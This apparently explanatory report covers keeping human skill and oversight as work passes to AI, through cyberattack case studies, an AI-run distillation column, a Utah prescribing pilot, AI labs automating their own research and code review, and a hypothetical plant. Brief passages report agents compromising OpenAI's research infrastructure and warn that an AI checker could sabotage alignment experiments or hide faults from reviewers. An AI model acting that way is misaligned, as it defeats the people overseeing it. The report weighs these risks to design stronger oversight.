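They also had time, because a grid that loses its control computers keeps supplying power until something opens a breaker or breaks down, and once the breakers are open, the equipment can be left off for hours. The weather was unusually mild for December, and hospitals had generators. A chemical reactor that had lost its cooling would have needed attention before someone could drive across the region.

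A distributor can learn from customers' phone calls where the power is out, even if its screens are blank. The attackers blocked this source of information when they flooded at least one call centre with thousands of calls, though SANS and E-ISAC thought the likelier aim was to frustrate customers.

CISA advised companies to practise for a control system that is actively making operations unsafe, as well as for one that has stopped, and this advice also applies to AI. Staff who expect a computer that has stopped will try to restart it, but if it is carrying out harmful commands, they first have to disconnect it from the equipment, and they need a way to do that without using the same computer.

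### Norsk Hydro, 2019

On 19 March 2019, attackers hit the office computers, but not the machines, of the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro. They used ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. It disabled 500 servers and 2,700 PCs, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*. About two hours passed before a worker at the company's operations centre in Hungary realized what was happening. The worker followed a scripted security procedure and took the entire network offline, cutting off some 35,000 employees.

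In *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, Briggs (2019) recounts that a colleague woke the company's head of information security at 4 a.m., when IT staff had already shut down the network. Staff could take this drastic step before senior managers had met because the company had written the procedure beforehand.

*Ransomware taught key lessons*, from the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, explains that most factories could keep running at first because their machines did not depend directly on the company's IT network. But staff soon ran out of information, because the customer lists and order books were on the network. The company had more than 50,000 dies, the tools that shape hot aluminium, and workers relied on software to know which one to take off the shelf. At the plant in Cressona, Pennsylvania, workers could no longer see the orders,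 so they did not know what to make. The plant's manager took old computers out of storage to print orders that customers had sent again by text or personal email. Salespeople put on safety gear and carried the printouts to the machines.

Extruded Solutions, the division that makes shaped aluminium parts, was disrupted most. Two days after the attack it was running at half capacity, according to Insurance Journal's *Norsk Hydro Unit Begins Operating at 50% of Capacity After Cyber Attack* (2019). After eight days it was at 70% to 80%, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 27*, but the division's building products unit had restarted only the day before and was at 20%. The company's smelters and rolling mills produced normally, but with more manual work. By 5 April most production was at or near its usual level, although billing and reporting were still late, according to Claims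 Journal's *Norsk Hydro’s Production Near Normal after Cyber Attack* (2019).

Hydro restored its computers more slowly than its aluminium production. Three weeks after the attack, the company had four working PCs in the United States. Halvor Molland, its head of communication, said most of the group had to manage for six to eight weeks as if it had thrown out every computer and mobile phone. Hydro put the total cost at about 800 million Norwegian kroner.

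Some Hydro plants coped better with the cyberattack because they had kept information on paper. At Lichtervelde in Belgium, a sales manager who distrusted the IT system printed all the orders every Monday. When the attack came early on a Tuesday, the plant kept working almost as usual. A team in Hamburg had printed lists of its 16,000 spare parts months earlier as part of an emergency plan, according to Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack*. The company's hydropower stations were unaffected because Norwegian rules require their control systems to be separate from the office network.

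Automation had also removed some of the ways to work by hand. Molland told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that some machines were so automated that no current employee had ever run them manually, and that retired workers came back to offer help. The company had taken away "a few too many buttons", in Molland's words, and concluded that it should put some manual controls back.

This looks like the generation effect that Bainbridge described. But the accounts differ on what the pensioners did. Briggs writes that they knew the old paper system, while BloombergQuint reports that those at the Magnor plant in Norway helped print and sort orders. Headlines credited pensioners with saving the company, but Molland would not go that far. The evidence that Norsk Hydro had lost the skill to run its machines is therefore one executive's recollection, which includes no count of the machines or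 people involved.

Even so, a company can't plan to rely on pensioners. Those at Norsk Hydro were volunteers who happened to live nearby and still remembered the work. If a plant automated a machine 30 years ago, there may be no one left who remembers how to run it by hand.

### The distillation column at ENEOS Materials

Neither attack involved people taking control back from AI. The ENEOS Materials column in Yokkaichi, Japan, is one of the best-documented cases of a plant giving AI direct control of a task people used to do, and its owners prepared carefully in case the AI failed.

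The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. According to Yokogawa (2022), people did this work because PID controllers do not handle several disturbances at once or changing targets well, and advanced process control works poorly with liquids that vaporize quickly and with large changes in the raw material.

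The two companies used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns from a score. They trained the model on a simulator of the plant, where its mistakes could do no damage. Engineers then compared its choices with past records, including those from times when something had gone wrong, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers could not explain the model's behaviour or saw no clear energy saving, they trained it further, according to Control Global.

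For the next six months the AI only gave advice. Operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the settings they accepted into the control system. If the AI advised them as often as they had adjusted the valves, they saw about 17,500 recommendations. The published accounts omit how many they rejected, the number that would have been most useful to another company planning the same step.

The AI then controlled the column directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. No one took over manually, and all the product met its specification. Over about a year, in which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, the AI used 40% less steam than the operators had, according to Yokogawa (2023). ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. By 2026 the system had been in use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, and the company had traced no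 problems to the model.

ENEOS Materials kept its existing alarms and interlocks, and fixed rules limit what the AI can do. Operators can switch the AI off and go back to the ordinary control system. The company also planned how staff would respond if the AI malfunctioned.

All of this comes from the plant's owner and its supplier. Yokogawa sells the system, issued the press releases jointly with its customer and sponsored the Control Global article, which reports a talk at Yokogawa's conference. The basic facts are probably right, since a plant would be unlikely to keep using a controller for four years if it often spoiled the product. The 40% figure is harder to judge without the underlying data, and it compares the AI with manual control rather than with the best conventional system engineers might have built.

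### Do the operators still know how to run it?

Switching off an AI on most automated equipment returns the work to a simpler machine. At this column, no simpler machine could do the task well, so an operator who turns the AI off has to go back to adjusting the two valves.

The published accounts don't cover whether anyone still practises this. Yokogawa lists the end of manual inputs among the benefits, and noted in its report on the 35-day test that staff only had to monitor. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, the AI has made about 140,000 in four years that people would otherwise have made. An operator who joined in 2023 may never have made one. ENEOS Materials named the retirement of experienced staff as one of the pressures that make such AI attractive, so the people who know the column best are leaving.

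Nobody had to take over from the AI during the 35 days, so that period is good evidence about the AI but doesn't show whether the operators could have done so. The company prepared carefully, but the simulator, the engineering review and the six months of advice all tested whether the AI could do the operators' job. To find out whether the operators can still do it, the company would have to switch the AI off and watch them work.

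An operator who took over the column clumsily would probably waste steam or spoil some product, but the interlocks would still stop anything worse. The column is therefore a fairly safe place both to lose the skill of manual control and to practise it.

### What can Utah's thresholds detect?

ENEOS Materials let its AI act alone after a period of giving advice. A pilot in Utah instead reduces physician review as the number of patients grows. On 5 October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health began to issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.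 After that, a physician reviews only a weekly sample.

How much this can reveal depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. If it makes them independently at a rate p, the chance that at least one turns up among n patients is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The next table applies this formula. The size of the weekly sample is an assumption.

| Share of prescriptions that are wrong | Chance of at least one among the first 100 patients | Among the first 500 | In a weekly sample of 20 |
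|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Almost 100% | 64% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 2% |

If the AI is wrong one time in 20, the physician will almost certainly see a mistake in the first 100 approvals. But if it is wrong one time in 100, there is more than a one in three chance that the physician will see no mistakes before the checks loosen. At the usual 95% confidence, the error rate could still be as high as about 3% after 100 patients without a mistake, and about 0.6% after 500.

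These figures assume the physician recognizes every mistake. When 1% of prescriptions are wrong, a physician who misses half of the mistakes has a 39% chance of catching at least one among the first 100 patients, down from 63%. Some mistakes may also be impossible to spot at the time, for example when a patient has left something out or reacts badly weeks later.

The weekly sample, by contrast, is meant to show whether the AI is getting worse, but it will do that slowly. With 20 patients a week and an error rate of 1%, a reviewer would see a mistake about once every five weeks. If an update raised the rate to 5%, the reviewer would see about one a week, and it might take several weeks to be sure this wasn't just bad luck. It would be safer to restart the count at zero after each major update, and to check a larger share of unusual patients than of ordinary ones.

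Thresholds like these suit acne creams better than a chemical plant. A wrong cream usually does limited harm, the patient can stop using it, and the treatment can wait for a doctor. Doctors also treat acne outside the pilot, so Utah will not soon run out of people who can do the job. A company that hands a plant task over to AI completely would also need thresholds for its operators, such as how long they can go without running the process by hand.

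### What official rules ask for

In December 2025 nine security agencies from seven countries, including Britain, Germany and the United States, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025), a guide to using AI in industrial control. The last of its four principles covers oversight and safe failure, and starts from the position that people remain responsible for safety.

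Under this principle, the agencies ask companies to list every AI component and everything that relies on it, log the AI's inputs and outputs, and define the limits of safe behaviour. They urge particular caution with AI that acts directly on a process, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. If AI changes the control logic, companies should add points where a person has to intervene, triggered by safety limits or readings from other sensors. The agencies say one benefit of involving people in decisions is that it keeps them trained for emergencies.

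Companies should also work out how to bypass or replace the AI and include this in their emergency procedures. The agencies warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They suggest training staff to check the AI's output by other means, including their own senses, which would give them some of the independent information they need to take over.

The agencies recommend that AI-controlled processes be able to revert to traditional automation or manual operation. For the ENEOS Materials column, only manual operation could fully replace the AI, so how well the fallback works depends on how practiced the operators are. The advice is voluntary and based on the agencies' judgment rather than on tests of whether companies that follow it manage takeovers better.

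The European Union's AI Act goes further by making human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. Companies that use such systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, including this duty, to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety laws already cover. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

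The oversight duty covers understanding, correcting and stopping the AI, but it does not clearly require anyone to be able to do the AI's work afterward. A company could satisfy it with a well-trained supervisor and a reliable off switch, and still have nobody who can run the process without the AI.

### Does practice work?

In 1983, Bainbridge proposed a simple remedy, letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. If managers found this laughable, Bainbridge added, they would have to provide simulator practice.

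A simulator lets people practise for events that are too rare or too dangerous to rehearse on the real plant, such as start-ups and emergencies. It can reproduce only the faults its designers thought of, so Bainbridge recommended using it to teach general ways of finding and handling faults rather than a fixed response to each one. Companies that adopt AI through reinforcement learning may already have a simulator, so cost is less of an obstacle for them than it used to be. ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa built one accurate enough to train the AI, and operators could practise the same task on it.

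Running the real plant by hand also tests the equipment, and can reveal that a valve has seized or that someone has removed a button. The evidence that it maintains human skill is mixed. The Polish colonoscopy doctors got worse at finding growths without AI even though they still did nearly half of their examinations without it, while the Japanese doctors, who also alternated, did not get worse. Neither study was designed to test whether practice prevents the decline, but the Polish result suggests that regular manual work may not be enough if people learn to pay less attention whenever they expect help.

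Returning a task to people for short periods may help them notice failures. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this with a flight simulation in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). Some participants took back an automated engine-monitoring task for ten minutes. Afterwards, they detected more automation failures than participants whose task had stayed automated throughout. The experiment only measured monitoring within a session, so it doesn't show whether people could still do a complicated job by hand after years of automation.

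Crews can practice running a plant by hand and still keep most of what the AI saves. Suppose the ENEOS Materials column has five crews and each runs it by hand for one eight-hour shift a month. People would then control it about 5.5% of the time. If they used as much steam as operators did before the AI, the overall steam saving would fall from 40% to about 38%. The company would also have to accept some extra work and perhaps some spoiled product. Where manual control is itself dangerous, a simulator is the better choice.

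Nobody knows whether one shift a month is enough, and the answer will differ between tasks. A company could find out for its own staff by withdrawing the AI without warning, on a simulator or during a quiet period at the plant, and measuring how long each crew takes to steady the process. The test should include the newest operators, who have never run the process without AI.

Such a test has to cover the work as well as the response to the alarm. Norsk Hydro had rehearsed for a cyberattack, had detailed plans and mobilized quickly, although it had not imagined an attack on that scale. Its drills had prepared people to report the attack, shut down the network and set up a crisis team, but had not taught the current workforce to run the most automated machines by hand.

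## In what order are AI developers handing over their own work?

AI companies have handed much of their own work to AI since early 2025, and several have published figures on it. Their documents suggest that they handed over writing code first, then running experiments, and are only beginning to hand over choosing experiments. AI started reviewing code while it was still taking over the job of writing it.

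### Writing code and running experiments

Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, Claude wrote a few percent of the code the company added to its products and systems. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects similar statements from Google (75% of new code) and OpenAI (80%).

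The three companies measure AI-written code differently, and all of them sell AI that writes code. Still, the rise is too large to be explained by how they count, and Anthropic's method misses some of the code Claude writes. But the figures are a poor guide to how much of the work AI does. A typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

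Engineers still set the goals and approve the results, but they may do so without reading the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the best figures for experiments. The company sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January 2026 the agents mostly wrote code. By August they did more of everything, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output.

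Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. These figures count running time, and an agent may get much more or much less done in eight hours than a researcher does. In the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

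AI does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 its best model made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 its best model made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so it is weak evidence of speedups in real training runs.

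Bodkin and colleagues also report Anthropic's own estimate that Claude led 26% of all the company's research and development work in August 2026. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved. By the same estimate, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise in this sense without understanding what the AI has done.

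### Can AI choose the experiments?

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this separately from programming, using eight open-ended problems from AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model or person under test only described experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI coder ran everyone's experiments on a single chip, with up to 40 hours of computing per attempt.

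Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared 20 models with the best human attempt. Their measure is

expert's computing time / model's computing time

for reaching the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

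The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled only every 14.6 months, and that rate did not increase. The speed at which models reach good results has therefore improved faster than the quality of their final results.

Every problem came with a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, two older Claude models did about half as well or worse, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The experts did not try this version, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done.

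The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether its result was due to chance. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. The test also did not include choosing which problem to work on.

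Anthropic found a similar limit in its own researchers' sessions. It selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time. A model could be useful as a second opinion but make research worse if it replaced the researcher.

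When Anthropic published these figures, it still saw large gaps in Claude's judgment about which engineering and research goals to choose. It thought people were better, for now, at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

That view is compatible with TasteVal, because Jaffe and Sherburn measured how efficiently a model reaches a goal that a computer can score, not how well it chooses the goal. A company with a reliable score can already let AI choose the next experiment. It has much less reason to let AI decide which problem matters or what a result means. OpenAI says its people still make those decisions and also decide whether to expand, pause or release a system.

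### Ease, cost or danger?

How easy a task is to automate best explains when developers hand it to AI. AI first took over work that a computer can test quickly, and it has made the least progress on work for which nobody can define a score. Anthropic says its employees start with tasks that someone else has specified, later receive a goal and choose the method, and eventually decide which goals are worth pursuing. AI is taking over work in roughly the same order, which is why it tends to take over beginners' tasks early.

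Cost explains only part of this order. Programming takes up many well-paid hours, so a company trying to save money would hand it over early. But that company would also have wanted to hand over the choice of experiments early, because someone who needs half the computing to reach a result saves it a great deal. That task is going late because AI was bad at it. GPT-4, from 2023, scored only 0.03 on Jaffe and Sherburn's measure. AI companies also seem to care more about speed than about saving on wages. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices customers pay.

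Danger has changed the conditions under which AI works more than the order in which developers hand tasks to it. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, brought it back with restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted its Astra model further, and computing for experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Teams switched to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. The restrictions changed which models the researchers worked on and where, but did not return any type of task to people.

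### How much faster is the work going?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to answer this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff studied internal data on models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help.

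METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

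Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

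Well-specified tasks are also the easiest for AI to learn and for benchmarks to measure. The pace may have doubled on these tasks but not on work that needs judgment.

Researchers disagree about how much faster staff have to work to double the pace of progress. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent said AI let them produce about four times as much, a figure the company thinks is somewhat too high. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that speeding up researchers about fivefold would be enough.

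Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In its public report in August, the company wrote that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

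Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued on 6 November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Earlier that week, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. If the pace has doubled, people have half as long to check each new model unless the checking speeds up too.

### Review becomes the bottleneck

Suppose a company spends 80 hours writing a batch of code and 20 hours checking it. If AI makes the writing eight times as fast, the batch takes 10 + 20 = 30 hours, and checking is two thirds of the work. Even if writing took no time, the company could produce code only five times as fast as before. To go any faster, it has to check more quickly, check less or let AI do the checking. Anthropic says human review of code has already become a bottleneck there.

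*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company that was not an AI developer. It covers 196,212 code changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed, and the company reached that target in the tenth month.

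| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of such changes grew roughly ninefold. AI reviewed 84% of changes and people reviewed 68%, so at least 16% had an AI review and no human one. On those changes, the company had removed the human checkpoint between writing and release, so the two steps came close to forming an AI chain.

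Reviewers don't seem to have trusted AI's code more than their colleagues'. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and found that people were about as likely to review those labelled as AI's work as the others. There were more changes than people could read. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also suggests, from interviews, that a growing number of changes leads developers to use AI for review. In its survey, 79% had used AI to help understand a change. AI reviews also create some work, as 89% checked whether AI's comments were valid.

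Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same trend in open-source AI projects belonging to 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human comments per thousand lines of code fell by 64% for changes with traces of AI use and by 54% for other changes. People still reviewed about 80% of ordinary changes without such traces, as they had in 2024. For accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter, the share of changes that people reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to 40% in projects that were active throughout. This is only indirect evidence about oversight at AI companies, because longer code may need fewer comments per line and the companies may review their private code differently.

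Anthropic uses Claude to automatically review proposed changes before they go into its code. In a retrospective check, the company found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude.ai. All those bugs had got past the checks in place at the time, so AI review would have been a useful addition. But the comparison doesn't show how many bugs would get through if people stopped reviewing.

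### Why few reverts don't prove good oversight

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is somewhat reassuring. But it is much weaker evidence that people could still catch a serious mistake.

To revert a faulty change, somebody must first notice the fault and trace it to that change. People who no longer read the code are less likely to do either, so weaker oversight could even reduce the number of reverts. Developers can also fix a fault with another change instead of undoing the first. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes, although they could not tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. Reverts per developer grew 1.4 times, and their share of all changes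 stayed low partly because other changes grew faster. Some faults, such as a hidden security hole or code that nobody can maintain, may not lead to a revert for years.

Even a perfect count of faults would not show how well people review the code. If AI writes good code, few changes need undoing, whether reviewers study each one or approve it unread. Careless review becomes visible only when AI makes a serious mistake. Texas City's staffing likewise looked adequate through years of start-ups. A company could test its reviewers directly by planting harmless faults in some changes and counting how many they find.

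### Should AI take over safety work early or last?

People who want AI to take over safety research early argue that if AI speeds up everything except safety research, safety checks won't keep pace with the systems being checked. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could also do safety research and help solve alignment, the problem of making AI follow human intentions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) also presents automating safety research as one strategy for reducing the risks of powerful AI.

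Anthropic has published an encouraging example. In April 2026 its agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen both the problem and the scoring.

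Bodkin and colleagues argue for keeping people in charge of the checks, because AI's checking cannot replace human understanding until someone proves it adequate. The essay *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that AI could sabotage alignment experiments or corrupt the training of later models. A good checker can find faults in code written by AI, but a faulty checker can hide the faults in everything it checks while the company's records still look clean.

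A checker can miss mistakes without intending to sabotage the work. For example, if the same model writes and reviews the code, it may overlook the same mistake twice. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't assume safety research will keep pace, and Fortune (2026) reports that many AI safety experts share this doubt.

The disagreement over safety research depends largely on whether people find it easier to check an AI's research than to do the research themselves. Checking is easier when results can be scored reliably, as in Anthropic's example, but many safety questions have no reliable score. Baig and colleagues showed models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error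 is about ten percentage points, so the model may have done little better than chance. This evidence suggests that AI is ready to run many safety experiments but not to decide which ones are worth running.

For review and monitoring, it matters more whether AI adds a check or replaces one. A company can let AI block a change but still require a person to approve it, much as reactor operators can start emergency cooling freely but need strong evidence to stop it. This causes some false alarms but keeps the human check, which is also a bottleneck. The company that He and colleagues studied eventually let some changes through with AI review and automatic approval.

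Bodkin and colleagues propose a way for people to keep understanding the work without reading every line. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research or code and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI's help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. If a tenth of the work would fail an audit, a trial of 22 audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. The trial would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. No AI company has tried it yet, and an audit can show that people understand the work but not that it is safe.

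## How would the three orders compare in one plant?

Nobody has compared the three orders in similar workplaces, so this section uses a hypothetical plant with invented hours and scores.

The operators of a hypothetical chemical unit spend 145 hours a week on eight tasks. They adjust valves from the control room, log readings, and walk round the unit looking and listening for trouble. They draw samples of hot or toxic liquid for the laboratory. When alarms sound, they sort the important ones from the rest and work out the cause. They also start up and shut down the unit, schedule production, and close valves by hand to isolate leaks.

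The danger score measures danger to the workers who do the task or stand nearby, not the disaster a mistake could cause. The ease score measures how reliably AI could do the task. Both run from 1 to 5.

| Task | Hours a week | Danger to workers | Ease for AI | Keeps operators informed and in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve adjustment | 40 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| Logging | 14 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| Field rounds | 42 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
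| Sampling | 10 | 5 | 3 | No |
| Alarm sorting | 20 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Start-up and shutdown | 6 | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| Scheduling | 12 | 1 | 3 | No |
| Leak isolation | 1 | 5 | 1 | Yes |

In this example, the 123 hours that the six tasks marked "yes" take count as practice. Sampling doesn't count because the laboratory reports the same result whoever fills the bottle, and scheduling doesn't count because it is more about delivery dates than about how the process behaves.

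Suppose the company uses one of three rules to choose three tasks to hand to AI. Under danger-first, it chooses the tasks with the highest danger scores. Under cost-first, it chooses those that take the most hours, and under easiest-first, those with the highest ease scores.

| | Danger-first | Cost-first | Easiest-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI takes | Sampling, start-up and shutdown, leak isolation | Field rounds, valve adjustment, alarm sorting | Valve adjustment, logging, alarm sorting |
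| Hours handed over | 17 | 102 | 74 |
| Practice hours left, out of 123 | 116 | 21 | 49 |
| What people still see | The readings and the equipment, every day | The readings they log, but little of the equipment | The equipment, but less of the readings |
| What they can check | Most of what happens in normal running | Whether a reading looks odd, but not easily why | Whether the equipment matches what the AI reports |
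| What they can take over | Normal running, but not a start-up | Very little without preparation | Work out in the plant, but not easily the controls |

### The catch in each result

Danger-first leaves people the most practice because the dangerous tasks take so little time. But it gives AI the two tasks it does worst, start-up and leak isolation, which also produce few records to learn from. People also lose practice at start-up. If the AI stopped halfway through a start-up, operators would have to take over a half-full, half-heated unit, a state they no longer work with. Most of their 116 hours of practice would be in steady running, and that experience can mislead people during a start-up, as it did at Institute.

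Danger-first also saves only 17 hours, so a company that wants larger savings will also hand over the next most dangerous task, field rounds. AI then does 59 hours of the work, and 74 practice hours remain, nearly all of them in the control room.

The 21 hours of work left to people under cost-first make the result look better than it is. Fourteen are spent logging readings, which people can do without taking them in. The other seven go to start-up, shutdown and leak isolation, but people lose the daily contact with the plant that would prepare them for that work.

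Companies are already automating field rounds. Hydrocarbon Engineering describes a system from Shell and Yokogawa in which robots with cameras and sensors look for leaks, misaligned valves and unusual sounds. If the robots find nothing wrong, the company doesn't send an operator out. The robots may well catch a leak sooner than a person on a fixed schedule would. But operators would visit the equipment mainly when something seemed wrong, and slowly forget how it looks and sounds when it is running well.

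The cost-first order leaves 43 hours of human work a week, about one full-time job. The unit runs 168 hours a week, so one person could be there only about a quarter of the time. A company that cut its staff to match would have nobody to spare in an upset.

Under easiest-first, 42 of the 49 remaining practice hours are field rounds. Operators would still know the equipment well but would rarely handle the controls or diagnose a fault from the screens. An operator on a round might notice a pump shaking without knowing how the AI had just changed the flow through it.

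### Keeping alarm sorting with people

Suppose the company still goes easiest-first, but leaves alarm sorting with people and hands over scheduling instead. It saves less work, because AI takes 66 hours rather than 74, but the practice hours left rise from 49 to 69.

In this example, AI is slightly worse at scheduling than at sorting alarms, but people can usually spot a bad schedule before it does harm. The 20 hours are also useful, because sorting alarms keeps operators in practice at diagnosis.

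Some suppliers are taking the opposite approach. According to Hydrocarbon Processing, Honeywell has demonstrated a new control system at Borouge's complex in Abu Dhabi whose AI agents handle abnormal situations so that each operator can be responsible for more. Honeywell expects the system to help less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. It may do so while the AI works, but if the AI fails, an operator with little experience and a larger area to cover would have to sort the alarms alone.

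A company that ignored all three rules could do better still. If it handed over sampling, scheduling and valve adjustment, 62 hours of work would go to AI and 83 practice hours would remain. None of the rules leads to that combination, because none of them accounts for what people learn from a task.

### Which results depend on the invented scores?

Only 22 of the 145 hours don't count as practice, so a company that hands over 74 hours loses at least 52 hours of practice, whichever tasks it chooses. This result depends only on the hours and on which tasks count as practice.

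The danger-first result depends on how the company defines "danger". Suppose it scored each task by how severe a disaster a mistake could cause, instead of by the danger to workers. Sampling might drop to 2, and alarm sorting might rise to 5 because someone could dismiss the one alarm that matters. AI would then take alarm sorting, start-up and leak isolation. Operators would keep 96 practice hours, still the most of the three orders, but would lose practice at both diagnosis and start-up.

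The cost-first result assumes that every hour is worth the same and that every task costs the same to automate. But a robot that can walk round a plant may cost far more than software that logs readings. If the robot is too expensive, the company automates the next largest task, logging, instead, and ends up automating the same three tasks as under easiest-first. The gap between 21 and 49 practice hours therefore depends entirely on the price of automating field rounds.

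That price may fall, and robots may soon do physical work as well as inspections. Indian Chemical News reports that ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, is building a robot to turn valves and lift heavy equipment in high-risk areas. It is due to start work by the end of 2026. If it performs well, leak isolation should get a higher ease score too.

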